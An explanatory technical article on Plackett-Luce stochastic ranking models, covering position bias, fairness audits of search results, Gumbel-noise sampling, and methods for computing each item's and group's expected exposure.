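# Plackett-Luce models for stochastic ranking and how they allocate exposure across demographic groups

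## Why the order of a list is a question of fairness

A Plackett-Luce model is a probability distribution over the possible orders of a set of items. It calculates the probability of each order from one score per item, and items with high scores tend to appear near the top. The model is named after R. Duncan Luce, whose book *Individual Choice Behavior* appeared in 1959, and Robin Plackett, who published a paper on the analysis of permutations in 1975. A classic search engine shows one fixed order for a given request, but a search engine, job site or recommender that uses a Plackett-Luce model can draw a new order each time, so different items can appear in the best places. The scores determine how often each item appears there. Whoever trains the model can therefore influence how much attention women and men, or members of other demographic groups, receive over many draws.

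The order of a list matters because people read from the top and often stop early. This does little harm when the items are library books, but when they are job applicants, rental hosts or writers, a place near the top brings interviews, bookings or readers, and a place on page four may bring nothing.

### How a ranker learns to sort

Engineers usually build rankers with a method called learning to rank. When a user sends a query, the system gathers items that might answer it and computes features for each one. Features are numbers that describe the match between the item and the query, such as a job candidate's years of experience or the overlap between their listed skills and the required ones. Using past queries whose items have relevance labels, engineers train a model, which may be a linear formula or a neural network, to turn features into a score. For a new query, the system scores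 every item and sorts the items by score.

Relevance means how useful an item is for the query. It can be a grade from a human judge or a probability. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a probability, so a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who send this query find the applicant relevant.

To compare two orders of the same items, one needs a measure of utility, the value of the list to the person who reads it. The common measures multiply the relevance of the item at each rank by a position weight and add up the products. The position weight vⱼ is the share of users assumed to look at rank j, and v₁ is the weight of the top rank. Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, is the best known of these measures:

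DCG = Σⱼ vⱼ · (relevance of the item at rank j), with vⱼ = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The weights fall from 1 at rank one to 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431 at the next three ranks, and to 0.289 at rank ten. A common variant replaces relevance with 2^relevance − 1, which gives extra weight to the highest grades. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides the result by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1 for any query.

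Sorting by relevance always gives the order with the highest utility. Suppose a list has an item of relevance 0.88 at rank 1 and an item of relevance 0.89 at rank 2. Swapping them raises the utility by (v₁ − v₂) × 0.01, where v₁ and v₂ are the weights of the two ranks. Swapping any misplaced pair gives a similar gain, so no unsorted list can be optimal as long as the weights fall with rank. Information retrieval researchers have known this since the 1970s as the Probability Ranking Principle. It still guides the design of ranking systems, although it does not account for the items' own interests.

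### How much attention each rank gets

The DCG weights are a convention, but researchers have also measured how attention falls with rank. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, and got usable data from 29 of them. The students viewed the first two results almost equally often, but their first click was far more often on the top result than on the second. Attention dropped again after about rank six, where the students had to scroll, a step that a smooth formula would miss. It then stayed fairly level to the end of the page.

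The gap between looking and clicking at the top could mean that Google's first result was better. To test this, the researchers ran a second phase, with usable data from 16 students, in which some unknowingly received the top two results swapped. Independent judges rated the summaries. When students clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the better one 15 times out of 16 if it was listed first, but 7 times out of 17 if it was listed second. The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to people trusting a high rank as a sign of quality.

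Eye tracking needs a laboratory. A running website can use a swap experiment instead, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, describe and carry out. They assume that a user clicks on a result only after looking at it, so that

P(click at rank j) = vⱼ · P(click, once seen)

The site's log records clicks but not glances, so a result without clicks may be either poor or unseen. If the site moves the same result from rank 1 to rank j for some randomly chosen users, its quality stays the same, and the ratio of the two click rates gives vⱼ / v₁. Researchers did this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21. The measured weights fell to about 0.12 at the lowest, while the DCG formula gives 0.22 at rank 21. On that site, the usual formula overstates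 how much attention results near the bottom of the list receive. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains that swaps between other pairs of ranks also work. Its aim is to obtain the weights without deliberately disturbing anyone's results.

People also trust the ranking, so they are more likely to click on the same result when it is ranked higher, even when they would have looked at it either way. A swap experiment therefore measures the combined effect of attention and trust. For a job candidate, this may well be more useful than a measure of attention alone, because a candidate whose listing is seen but not clicked doesn't get an interview.

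### What sorting does to a small difference

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, give an example with ten job candidates. Five men each have a relevance of 0.89 and five women each have 0.88, where relevance is the probability that an employer will invite the person to an interview. Sorting puts the men at ranks 1 to 5 and the women at ranks 6 to 10. With DCG weights the men together receive 2.95 units of attention and the women 1.60, or 1.85 times as much for a difference in relevance of about 1%. (In their 2018 paper Singh and Joachims had a similar example with six applicants and put the women's loss of exposure at 30%. The weights they name there in fact make it 45%.)

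From here on, we use a smaller version that is easier to calculate by hand. Group A has candidates A1 and A2, and group B has candidates B1 and B2.

| Rank | Candidate | Relevance | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.89 | 0.631 |
| 3 | B1 | 0.88 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B2 | 0.88 | 0.431 |

Group A receives 1.631 in total attention and group B receives 0.931, a ratio of 1.75, while the ratio of their relevance is only 1.01. The employer gains almost nothing from ranking group A first. If the groups swapped places, with both B candidates on top, DCG would fall from 2.271 to 2.264, a loss of 0.3%.

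The one-point difference may also come from prejudice. Relevance here measures employers' decisions, and Singh and Joachims point out that a gap of a few points could come from a few per cent of employers who are biased against women. In the small example, one prejudiced employer in a hundred would be enough. Sorting by relevance then spreads the effect of that employer's prejudice, because all the other employers also see the women lower in the list.

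### Two documented cases

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find candidates. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited it without the company's help in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates over 78 queries and inferred gender from first names, a method that agreed with hand labels in 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked. For the queries where they could retrieve all or nearly all of the candidate list, they compared the share of women down to each rank with the share of women in the whole list. In nearly every query, women fell short of their overall share within the first page of 25 candidates. The gap had almost closed by rank 75 to 100. Part of such a gap is unavoidable, because a group of three people cannot be exactly 40% women, but a clear shortfall remained after the auditors subtracted this unavoidable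 part.

They also repeated queries over five days. Women in the top 25 and top 50 were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out, so they were less likely to stay on the first page.

LinkedIn had reported in 2019 that it reorders results to keep each gender's share close to its share among the retrieved candidates all the way down the list. The audit suggests that some such correction is in place but has the least effect at the top, where attention is greatest. However, the auditors used a cheaper account that shows only candidates within three steps of the account holder's network, and their queries may not resemble those of real recruiters. They also had no access to LinkedIn's relevance scores, which combine estimates of how qualified a candidate is and how likely they are to reply. The auditors therefore found a difference in attention between women and men but could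 not determine how much of it the scores would account for.

Image search can do a different kind of harm by distorting what viewers believe about a group. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, took the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 and compared them with US labour statistics. For an occupation with 50% women, their model predicts about 45% women in the images. They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerate stereotypes, with an even higher share of men in male-dominated jobs than in the labour statistics. In a later experiment, they asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later showed them image results with a manipulated gender balance and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, a small effect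 from a single viewing. Google's results may look quite different now.

### Drawing the order at random

No fixed order can make the four-candidate list fair. A1 and A2 have the same relevance, but one must rank above the other, and it gets more attention because the weights fall with every rank. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that a static ranking always violates the principle that items of the same relevance should get the same exposure. The two groups in the example cannot get equal exposure either, because whichever group holds rank 1 gets at least 1 + 0.431 = 1.431, which leaves at most 1.131 for the other.

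A system that answers the same query many times has another option. It can vary the order, and the advantage of standing on top then passes from one candidate to the next. A ranking policy is a rule that gives each possible order r of the items a probability π(r) for a given query; another name for it is a stochastic ranker. A fixed order is the special case in which one order has probability 1. Under a policy, the quantity of interest for an item is its expected exposure, the average position weight it receives over the orders drawn:

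E(i) = Σⱼ vⱼ · P(item i lands at rank j)

Here P is the sum of π(r) over all orders r that put item i at rank j. Group exposure is the mean of this quantity over the members of a group G:

E(G) = (1 / |G|) · Σ E(i), summed over the items i in G

Using the mean prevents a group from looking well treated merely because it is large. In the fixed order above, group A has a mean exposure of 0.815 and group B has 0.465. The ratio is still 1.75 because the groups are the same size.

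Four policies for the same candidates show how much room there is:

| Policy | E(A1) | E(A2) | E(B1) | E(B2) | Ratio of A to B | Expected NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A1, A2, B1, B2 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 1.75 | 1.000 |
| Shuffle within each group, A always on top | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 1.75 | 1.000 |
| Coin flip: A1, A2, B1, B2 or B1, B2, A1, A2 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
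| All 24 orders equally likely | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

Shuffling within each group gives equal exposure to candidates of equal relevance without reducing the employer's utility. This fully satisfies the principle of Diaz and colleagues but leaves the exposure gap between the groups unchanged, since relevances of 0.89 and 0.88 are not equal. The coin flip equalizes exposure between the groups, but A1 still gets more than A2. Only the last policy removes both differences, and it lowers utility by 0.15%. The loss is small because relevance hardly varies here. With one strong candidate and three very weak ones, a uniform shuffle would waste most employers' time, and a useful policy has to fall somewhere between sorting and shuffling. Where it should fall depends on what share of exposure one considers fair for each group.

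All these figures are averages. An employer who searches once sees one order, and somebody is at the bottom of it.

Four candidates have 24 possible orders, few enough to list the probability of each in a table. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a practical policy needs a more compact description. A Plackett-Luce model needs only ten scores, one for each candidate.

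## How the Plackett-Luce model draws a ranking

A Plackett-Luce model fills the list from the top, one place at a time, by drawing items at random without replacement. It first turns each item's score s into a positive strength, w = exp(s). Then it draws an item for rank 1 with chances proportional to the strengths, takes that item out of the pool, and draws rank 2 from the rest in the same way. This continues until the pool is empty.

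Suppose a model gives A1 and A2 a strength of 2 each, and B1 and B2 a strength of 1 each, so that the scores are ln 2 = 0.693 and 0. (These numbers exaggerate the gap between relevances of 0.89 and 0.88, but they make the arithmetic easy, and nothing forces a model's strengths to match the relevances.) The chance of the order A1, B1, A2, B2 is then a product of four draws:

- Rank 1: the strengths add up to 6, so A1 has a chance of 2/6.
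- Rank 2: without A1 they add up to 4, so B1 has a chance of 1/4.
- Rank 3: A2 and B2 remain, with a total of 3, so A2 has a chance of 2/3.
- Rank 4: only B2 remains, with a chance of 1.

The product is 1/18, or 5.6%. For any order r of n items, where rₖ is the item at rank k, the formula is

P(r) = Πₖ w(rₖ) / [w(rₖ) + w(rₖ₊₁) + … + w(rₙ)], for k = 1 to n

Each denominator adds up the strengths of the items that still have no place. Some papers use the word "score" for what we call strength, and "log score" for the score. The 24 orders of the four candidates fall into six patterns of four orders each:

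| Pattern from top to bottom | Chance of each order | Chance of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A A B B | 1/12 | 33.3% |
| A B A B | 1/18 | 22.2% |
| A B B A | 1/36 | 11.1% |
| B A A B | 2/45 | 17.8% |
| B A B A | 1/45 | 8.9% |
| B B A A | 1/60 | 6.7% |

Many sites show only the first K items. The chance of a particular top-K list is the same product, cut off after K factors (Oosterhuis, 2021, *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness*). Each denominator still includes every item not yet placed, even those that won't be shown. For example, the chance of a two-item list with A1 first and B1 second is 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12.

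An item's strength, relative to the strengths of the other remaining items, gives its chance of being drawn next. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, warn that its chance of getting into the sample, and so of appearing on the page, is not proportional to its probability in a single draw. In the example, A1 is twice as strong as B1 but only about 1.7 times as likely to make the top two (19/30 against 11/30). If the page has room for all four items, both always appear.

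The probability of a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number c to every score multiplies every strength by exp(c), and this factor cancels in each fraction.

### One peak, at the sorted order

The most likely order under the model is always the one that sorts the items by score. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) gives a short proof. Take any order in which an item of strength a stands directly above a stronger item of strength b, and let R be the total strength of everything below the two. Swapping them changes only one denominator, so

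P(before the swap) / P(after the swap) = (a + R) / (b + R)

This ratio is less than 1 because a is less than b. Each swap that puts the stronger candidate above the weaker one therefore makes the order more likely, and such swaps remain possible until the order is sorted. In the table, the order A1, B1, A2, B2 has a weaker candidate at rank 2 and a stronger one at rank 3. Here a = 1, b = 2 and R = 1, so the ratio is 2/3, which is also 1/18 divided by 1/12.

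Because a Plackett-Luce distribution has a single peak, it cannot represent some ranking policies. One policy considered earlier flips a coin between A1, A2, B1, B2 and B1, B2, A1, A2. To imitate it, a Plackett-Luce model would have to draw A2 almost every time after drawing A1 first, which requires A2 to have a much higher score than B2. It would also have to draw B2 almost every time after drawing B1 first, which requires the opposite. The model can still match the coin flip's equal group exposure by giving all four candidates the same score, but it cannot keep each group's members together while varying which group comes first.

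A single score also can't describe a candidate who divides opinion. A candidate's share of the remaining strength grows as others leave the pool, so one with a chance p of coming first has a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of coming last in a list of n. In a list of four, a candidate who comes first half the time comes last at most one time in eight. In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) makes the related point that a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the rankings of a population split on a polarising subject will probably misjudge that population's preferences.

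### Luce's choice axiom

Luce and Plackett arrived at the model independently. Luce started from a theory of how people choose. Its central assumption, the choice axiom, is that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may make them pick both less often, but they should still pick tea twice as often as coffee.

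The strengths follow from this assumption. Write P(i | S) for the chance of choosing i from a pool S, assume that all such chances are positive, and let wᵢ be the chance of choosing i from the full set. By the axiom, P(i | S) = P(j | S) · wᵢ / wⱼ for any two items i and j in S. Adding this up over all i in S gives 1 on the left, so

P(j | S) = wⱼ / (sum of wᵢ over all i in S)

Decision Science News, in an account of Luce's career, calls this the ratio rule. It covers a single choice. To get from choices to rankings, Luce added a ranking postulate, under which a person ranks a set by choosing the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. As Goodman and Nguyen note, the axiom and the postulate together yield the Plackett-Luce family. (They go on to derive the axiom itself from a different assumption, which they call Independence from the Past.)

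The model is now used well beyond psychology. With only two items, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons, and according to Nagpal, the common methods for training language models on human preferences rely on its assumptions. In search and recommendation, *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still describes the Plackett-Luce model as the general choice for a probabilistic ranking policy.

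### The red bus and the third candidate

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the axiom in 1960. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2023) gives a version in which a traveller is equally likely to choose a car or a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. A traveller who doesn't care about colour should still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. But the axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at one to one, so all three options get a third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third.

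The distortion grows with the number of copies. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a traveller who chooses any one bus over a train 60% of the time. Offered the train and buses in three colours, the traveller might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The ratio rule, with a strength of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, gives the train only 2/11, or 18%. Economists call this the duplicates problem, and experiments have found systematic violations of the axiom.

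As a theory of human choice, then, the axiom is often wrong. A ranker is in a different position, because it obeys the axiom by construction, and the objection becomes one about how it shares out places. Suppose a third candidate of strength 1, B3, joins group B:

| Chance of rank 1 | Before B3 joins | After B3 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in total | 4/6 = 66.7% | 4/7 = 57.1% |
| Group B in total | 2/6 = 33.3% | 3/7 = 42.9% |
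| Each A candidate | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Each B candidate | 16.7% | 14.3% |

Group A loses nearly ten percentage points although nothing about A1 or A2 has changed. Whether this is a fault depends on who B3 is. If B3 is another person looking for work, the result is defensible, because each existing candidate's chance has fallen to 6/7 of what it was, an A candidate still has twice the chance of a B candidate, and group B's total has grown because the group has grown. We measure group exposure by the group mean, and the ratio of means at rank 1 has not changed, although the ratio of totals has.

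If B3 is B1's own profile, posted again under a slightly different headline, B1 has raised their chance of the top place from 1/6 to 2/7 and lowered everyone else's. With five profiles in total, B1 would hold the top place half the time. Sellers on a marketplace who list one product many times would gain in the same way. The formula uses only scores, so it treats a duplicate profile the same as a profile from a different person.

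Economists have proposed several repairs. Gul and colleagues' own model, the attribute rule, first draws an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", and then an option that has it. Older alternatives include Tversky's elimination by aspects and the nested logit models that economists fit to choice data. For the duplicate profile, a two-stage draw would give B1's two entries a joint strength of 1 and then pick one of them, which leaves group A at 4/6. But someone has to decide what counts as a copy, and Gul and colleagues admit that the right attributes are rarely clear-cut. A scoring model may not distinguish between two nurses with the same training and years of experience, but making them share one place in the draw would be unfair to both. For job candidates, it therefore seems safer to merge only repeated profiles of the same person before ranking.

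The axiom also requires the strengths to stay fixed when the pool changes. They do if the model scores each candidate only on that candidate's own features. A neural network that takes the whole list as input can lower the scores of nearly identical candidates when they appear together, so the odds between two candidates may depend on the others.

### Drawing a whole ranking with one sort

Place-by-place drawing is easy to explain but slow for long lists. A simple program has to go through the remaining items again at every rank, which for 1,000 items means about 500,000 steps. The usual shortcut, which *PLR* (2026) calls a single "perturb-and-sort" operation, adds random noise to every score and sorts once. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians otherwise use for extreme values such as a river's highest level in a year. The steps are:

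1. Compute the score s of every item.
2. For each item, draw a separate random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the noisy score s + G, where G = −ln(−ln U) is the Gumbel noise.
4. Sort the items from the highest noisy score to the lowest. For a top-K list, keep the first K.

Here is one such draw for the four candidates (the last column belongs to the proof below):

| Candidate | Score s | U | Noise G | Noisy score | exp(−noisy score) |
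|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.693 | 0.30 | −0.186 | 0.508 | 0.602 |
| A2 | 0.693 | 0.62 | 0.738 | 1.431 | 0.239 |
| B1 | 0.000 | 0.81 | 1.557 | 1.557 | 0.211 |
| B2 | 0.000 | 0.15 | −0.640 | −0.640 | 1.897 |

The ranking is B1, A2, A1, B2. We can draw it without calculating the probability of any order. Drawing a ranking takes as much computation as a sort, which Oosterhuis gives as proportional to n log n, or around 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. Running the scoring model takes more computation, but the site does this only once per query, however many rankings it draws. *Towards Group-aware Search Success* (2024), for instance, evaluates its rankers on 100 sampled rankings per query.

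Low-precision random numbers can distort the draw. With 32-bit numbers, U can't come arbitrarily close to 1, so the noise can't exceed about 16.6 in a typical random number generator. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traces an error in a family of text generators to this limit. The entropy of the generated text, a measure of its variety, was 5.17 with 32-bit noise and 5.66 with 64-bit noise. Capping the 64-bit noise at the same limit lowered the entropy to 5.12, which confirmed the cause. Those text generators make enormous numbers of draws. In a list of a few hundred candidates, the effect should be negligible unless some scores lie very far behind, but it works against the weakest items, and 64-bit numbers avoid it.

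### Why the noise works

The proof turns the sort into a race between alarm clocks. It follows the sketch in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (Grover, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which takes the result from a 1977 paper by the psychologist John Yellott. *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (2017) uses the same race to construct the noise.

**From noisy scores to ringing times.** For each item, let T = exp(−(s + G)). Since G = −ln(−ln U), this simplifies to

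T = (−ln U) / w

The chance that −ln U exceeds a number x is the chance that U is below exp(−x), which is exp(−x). So P(T > t) = exp(−w·t), and T follows an exponential distribution with rate w. If each item has a clock that rings after a random time T, a clock with twice the rate rings after half the time on average. A higher noisy score means a smaller T, so sorting by noisy score from high to low gives the order in which the clocks ring. In the table above, B1's clock rings first, at 0.211.

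**Who rings first.** Let W be the sum of all strengths. Clock i rings first at time t if it rings at t while all the others are still silent. Adding up over all possible times gives

P(i first) = ∫ wᵢ exp(−wᵢt) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−wⱼt) dt = ∫ wᵢ exp(−Wt) dt = wᵢ / W

with t running from 0 to infinity. This is the model's first draw. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, illustrate it with a poster session where eight students and two professors arrive per hour on average. The first person to arrive is a student with a chance of 8/10.

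**Who rings next.** Suppose clock i has rung first, at time t. For any other clock j, the chance of staying silent for a further time u is

P(Tⱼ > t + u | Tⱼ > t) = exp(−wⱼ(t + u)) / exp(−wⱼt) = exp(−wⱼu)

which is the same as for a clock that has only just started. The wait so far makes no difference. The remaining clocks therefore begin a fresh race, and by the previous step clock j wins it with a chance of wⱼ / (W − wᵢ), which is the model's second draw. Repeating the argument down the list gives one factor per rank, and their product is the Plackett-Luce formula. Stopping after K clocks gives the top-K formula. ∎

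Kool and colleagues prove the same theorem without clocks, using the fact that the largest noisy score is independent of which item has it.

Yellott also proved the converse, that if independent noise with the same spread for every item produces a Plackett-Luce distribution, the noise must be Gumbel. Adding normally distributed noise instead still produces a stochastic ranker, but the odds between two candidates then depend on the rest of the pool, and the formulas above no longer apply.

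The ideas in this argument are old and appear in several fields. Economists used Gumbel noise to build models of choice by the 1970s, and computer scientists use the exponential race to take weighted samples from data streams. Nagpal points out that the Cox model of 1972, which medical statisticians use to study survival times, leads to the same product of fractions, with patients in place of clocks. Kool and colleagues credit a 2014 blog post by Tim Vieira for observing that the top K noisy scores form a sample without replacement. In 2019 they wrote that this was still not widely known, and that the popular software library PyTorch used the slower sequential method.

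### The scale of the scores sets the randomness

Engineers often divide the scores by a positive number τ, the temperature, before drawing, so that w = exp(s/τ). At a very high temperature all strengths approach 1 and every order becomes equally likely. As the temperature falls towards zero, the strongest remaining item wins almost every draw, and the ranker settles on the sorted order. For the four candidates the transition looks like this:

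| Temperature τ | Strength of A1 relative to B1 | Group A holds rank 1 | Group A holds ranks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.09 | 52% | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 94% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A uniform shuffle would give 50% and 17%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model approaches the earlier policy, which always keeps group A on top and shuffles within each group. A1 and A2 still swap places because their scores are equal. The model approaches a single fixed order only if all scores differ.

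*Towards Group-aware Search Success* reports that its rankings are almost uniformly random at a temperature of 8. The amount of randomness depends on the ratio of the score gaps to the temperature, so a model whose scores are ten times as far apart would need a temperature of 80 to get the same amount.

Huijben and colleagues show that raising the temperature τ is equivalent to scaling up the noise G. Sorting by s/τ + G gives the same order as sorting by s + τG, because multiplying every value by τ does not change the order.

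Engineers do not need a separate temperature setting if they train the scoring model as part of a Plackett-Luce ranker. Doubling all the scores in such a ranker has the same effect as halving the temperature, whereas it has no effect in a ranker that simply sorts. In the example, doubling the scores raises group A's share of the top place from 67% to 80%. Training therefore sets both the order and the amount of randomness, so two trained models can score people in the same order and still give group B very different chances of being seen first. Because the sorted order has the highest utility, training for utility alone tends to push the scores apart until little randomness remains.

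Reducing the spread of all the scores moves group A's chance of rank 1 towards one half, but it also narrows the differences between strong and weak candidates within each group. Adding a constant to the scores of group B alone avoids this because, by the choice axiom, the odds between any two members of the same group stay the same. In the example, adding 0.693 to the scores of B1 and B2 doubles their strengths and gives both groups an equal chance of rank 1.

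## Computing the exposure each item and group can expect

To calculate expected exposure, we need the probability that each candidate is placed at each rank. For the four candidates with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1, we first find each group's probability of holding a rank by adding the probabilities of the matching patterns among the six in the previous section. A member of group A holds rank 2 in the patterns A A B B, B A A B and B A B A, which gives 33.3% + 17.8% + 8.9% = 60%. The other ranks work the same way. Because the two members of each group are equally strong, each has half of their group's probability.

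| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (and A2) | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.697 |
| B1 (and B2) | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.367 | 0.584 |
| Group A in total | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 1.393 |
| Group B in total | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.733 | 1.168 |
| Position weight | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | |

A1's expected exposure is 0.333 × 1 + 0.300 × 0.631 + 0.233 × 0.5 + 0.133 × 0.431 = 0.697. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, call the table of all items and ranks the marginal rank matrix, M. Each row of M adds up to 1 because every item stands somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because every rank holds one item. With v for the list of position weights, all the exposures together are

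E = M · v

Two policies with the same table therefore give everyone the same exposure, even if they produce quite different orders.

### Why a 2-to-1 advantage shrinks to 1.19 to 1

Each A candidate is twice as strong as each B candidate but gets only 0.697 / 0.584 = 1.19 times as much exposure. One reason is that the 2-to-1 odds apply only while both candidates are still in the pool. Strong candidates tend to be placed early, so the lower ranks go mostly to weak ones. Group A is 2 times as likely as group B to hold rank 1, 1.5 times as likely to hold rank 2, 0.88 times as likely to hold rank 3 and 0.36 times as likely to hold rank 4.

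Survey statisticians use the Plackett-Luce draw to pick samples and call it successive sampling. Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, shows that at every rank after the first, weaker items have a higher chance of landing there, relative to their strength, than stronger ones. In every Plackett-Luce model, therefore, an item with twice another's strength gets at most twice its exposure, whatever the position weights are.

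Yu also proves that the chances of getting into the top K become more even as K grows. In the example, the ratio between the groups is 2 for the top place, 1.73 for the top two, 1.37 for the top three and 1 for all four. Exposure is a mixture of these chances, since we can also write it as

E(i) = Σ_K (v_K − v_(K+1)) · P(i is in the top K), with a weight of 0 after the last rank

The four differences between neighbouring weights are 0.369, 0.131, 0.069 and 0.431. The largest is for K = 4, and because every candidate is in the top four, each receives at least 0.431 just for being on the list. Above this floor, group A has 0.532 and group B has 0.307, a ratio of 1.73, so the floor accounts for most of the shrinkage.

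The ratio of group A's exposure to group B's is 1.38 when the A candidates are 4 times as strong as the B candidates, and 1.63 when they are 16 times as strong. It can never exceed 1.75, the ratio when every A candidate ranks above every B candidate.

### Exact probabilities for short lists

*Ranking metrics on non-shuffled traffic* (Gilotte, 2019) describes a faster method than listing every order, which was developed for advertising banners at the company Criteo. The next draw depends on which items have left the pool but not on the order in which they left, so the program can store one number per set of items instead of one per order.

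Let f(S) be the probability that the items in the set S fill the first places, in any order. Write w(S) for the total strength of S and W for the total strength of all items. Starting from f = 1 for the empty set, the program works up to larger sets:

f(S) = Σ f(S without i) · wᵢ / (W − w(S without i)), summed over the items i in S

The probability that item i lands at rank k is then

P(i at rank k) = Σ f(S) · wᵢ / (W − w(S)), summed over all sets S of k − 1 items without i

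The probability that A1 takes rank 3 is a sum over the pairs that can fill the first two places. A2 and B1 fill them with probability 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 2/5 = 0.15. Only A1 and B2 then remain, and A1 takes rank 3 with probability 2/3, so this pair contributes 0.10. The pair A2 and B2 contributes another 0.10, and the pair B1 and B2 contributes 1/15 × 1/2 = 0.033. The sum is 0.233, as in the table.

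This takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, or 21 million for 20 items, and each further item roughly doubles the work. Gilotte gives a higher figure, n² · 2ⁿ, and a practical limit of about 16 items, because Criteo needs the probabilities given the particular set of products in a banner. If the page shows only the top K items, the program only needs the sets with fewer than K items. With 100 candidates, there are 5,051 such sets for the top 3 and about two trillion for the top 10.

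### Integrating over arrival times

For longer lists, we can avoid the sets by using the exponential race, in which items are ranked in the order their clocks ring. Suppose A1's clock rings at time t. Each other clock j has already rung with probability 1 − exp(−wⱼt), independently of the rest. A1's rank is one plus the number of other clocks that have already rung. This number is a sum of independent yes/no variables with different probabilities, so it has a Poisson-binomial distribution.

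It remains to average over the time at which item i's own clock rings. The quantity u = exp(−wᵢt) turns out to be uniform between 0 and 1, so

P(i at rank k) = ∫₀¹ P(exactly k − 1 of the others have rung) du

where clock j has rung with probability 1 − u^(wⱼ/wᵢ). For A1 at rank 4, all three others must have rung. The integral is ∫ (1 − u)(1 − √u)² du = 2/15 = 0.133, which agrees with the table.

In general, a computer evaluates the integrand at Q values of u. At each value it builds the distribution of the count by adding one competitor at a time. If the new competitor has rung with probability p, then

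new P(count = m) = (1 − p) · old P(count = m) + p · old P(count = m − 1)

For the top K ranks of all n items, this takes about n² · K · Q steps. With 1,000 items, a page of 10 and 100 values of u, that is a billion simple operations, which take seconds on a modern computer. A program can reduce the work by a factor of n if, for each value of u, it builds the distribution of the count once for all items and then removes each item separately. However, the removal magnifies rounding errors for items that have almost certainly rung. *An Algorithm for Computing the Distribution Function of the Generalized Poisson-Binomial Distribution* (2017) uses a fast Fourier transform to compute this kind of distribution. That may help when one wants every rank of a long list, but the simple recursion is enough for a page of ten.

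The yes/no variables are independent only once the time is fixed. *Stochastic Rank Aggregation* (2013) uses the same recursion but treats an item's pairwise contests as independent without fixing the time, which gives wrong probabilities in a Plackett-Luce model. For example, A1 beats A2 half the time and each B candidate two times in three. Multiplying these chances gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, but A1 comes first with probability 0.333. The contests are linked because when A1 rings early, it wins all of them. *Offline Evaluation of Ranked Lists using Parametric Estimation of Propensities* (2022) runs a similar recursion and then rescales the table until its rows and columns add up to 1. This corrects the sums but does not guarantee the right probabilities.

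The required Q depends on the strengths. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, integrate over the same race to find the probability that every item in one set ranks above every item in another. They prove that, if the total strength stays within a fixed range, the number of points needed grows at most in proportion to the size of the upper set and to one over the permitted error. In the example, the pattern A A B B, with both A candidates above both B candidates, has probability ∫ (1 − u)² du = 1/3. *Mult-DPO* (2026) multiplies out the integrand instead, which gives 1 − 2 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. This avoids numerical integration, but the number of terms doubles with each additional item in the upper set.

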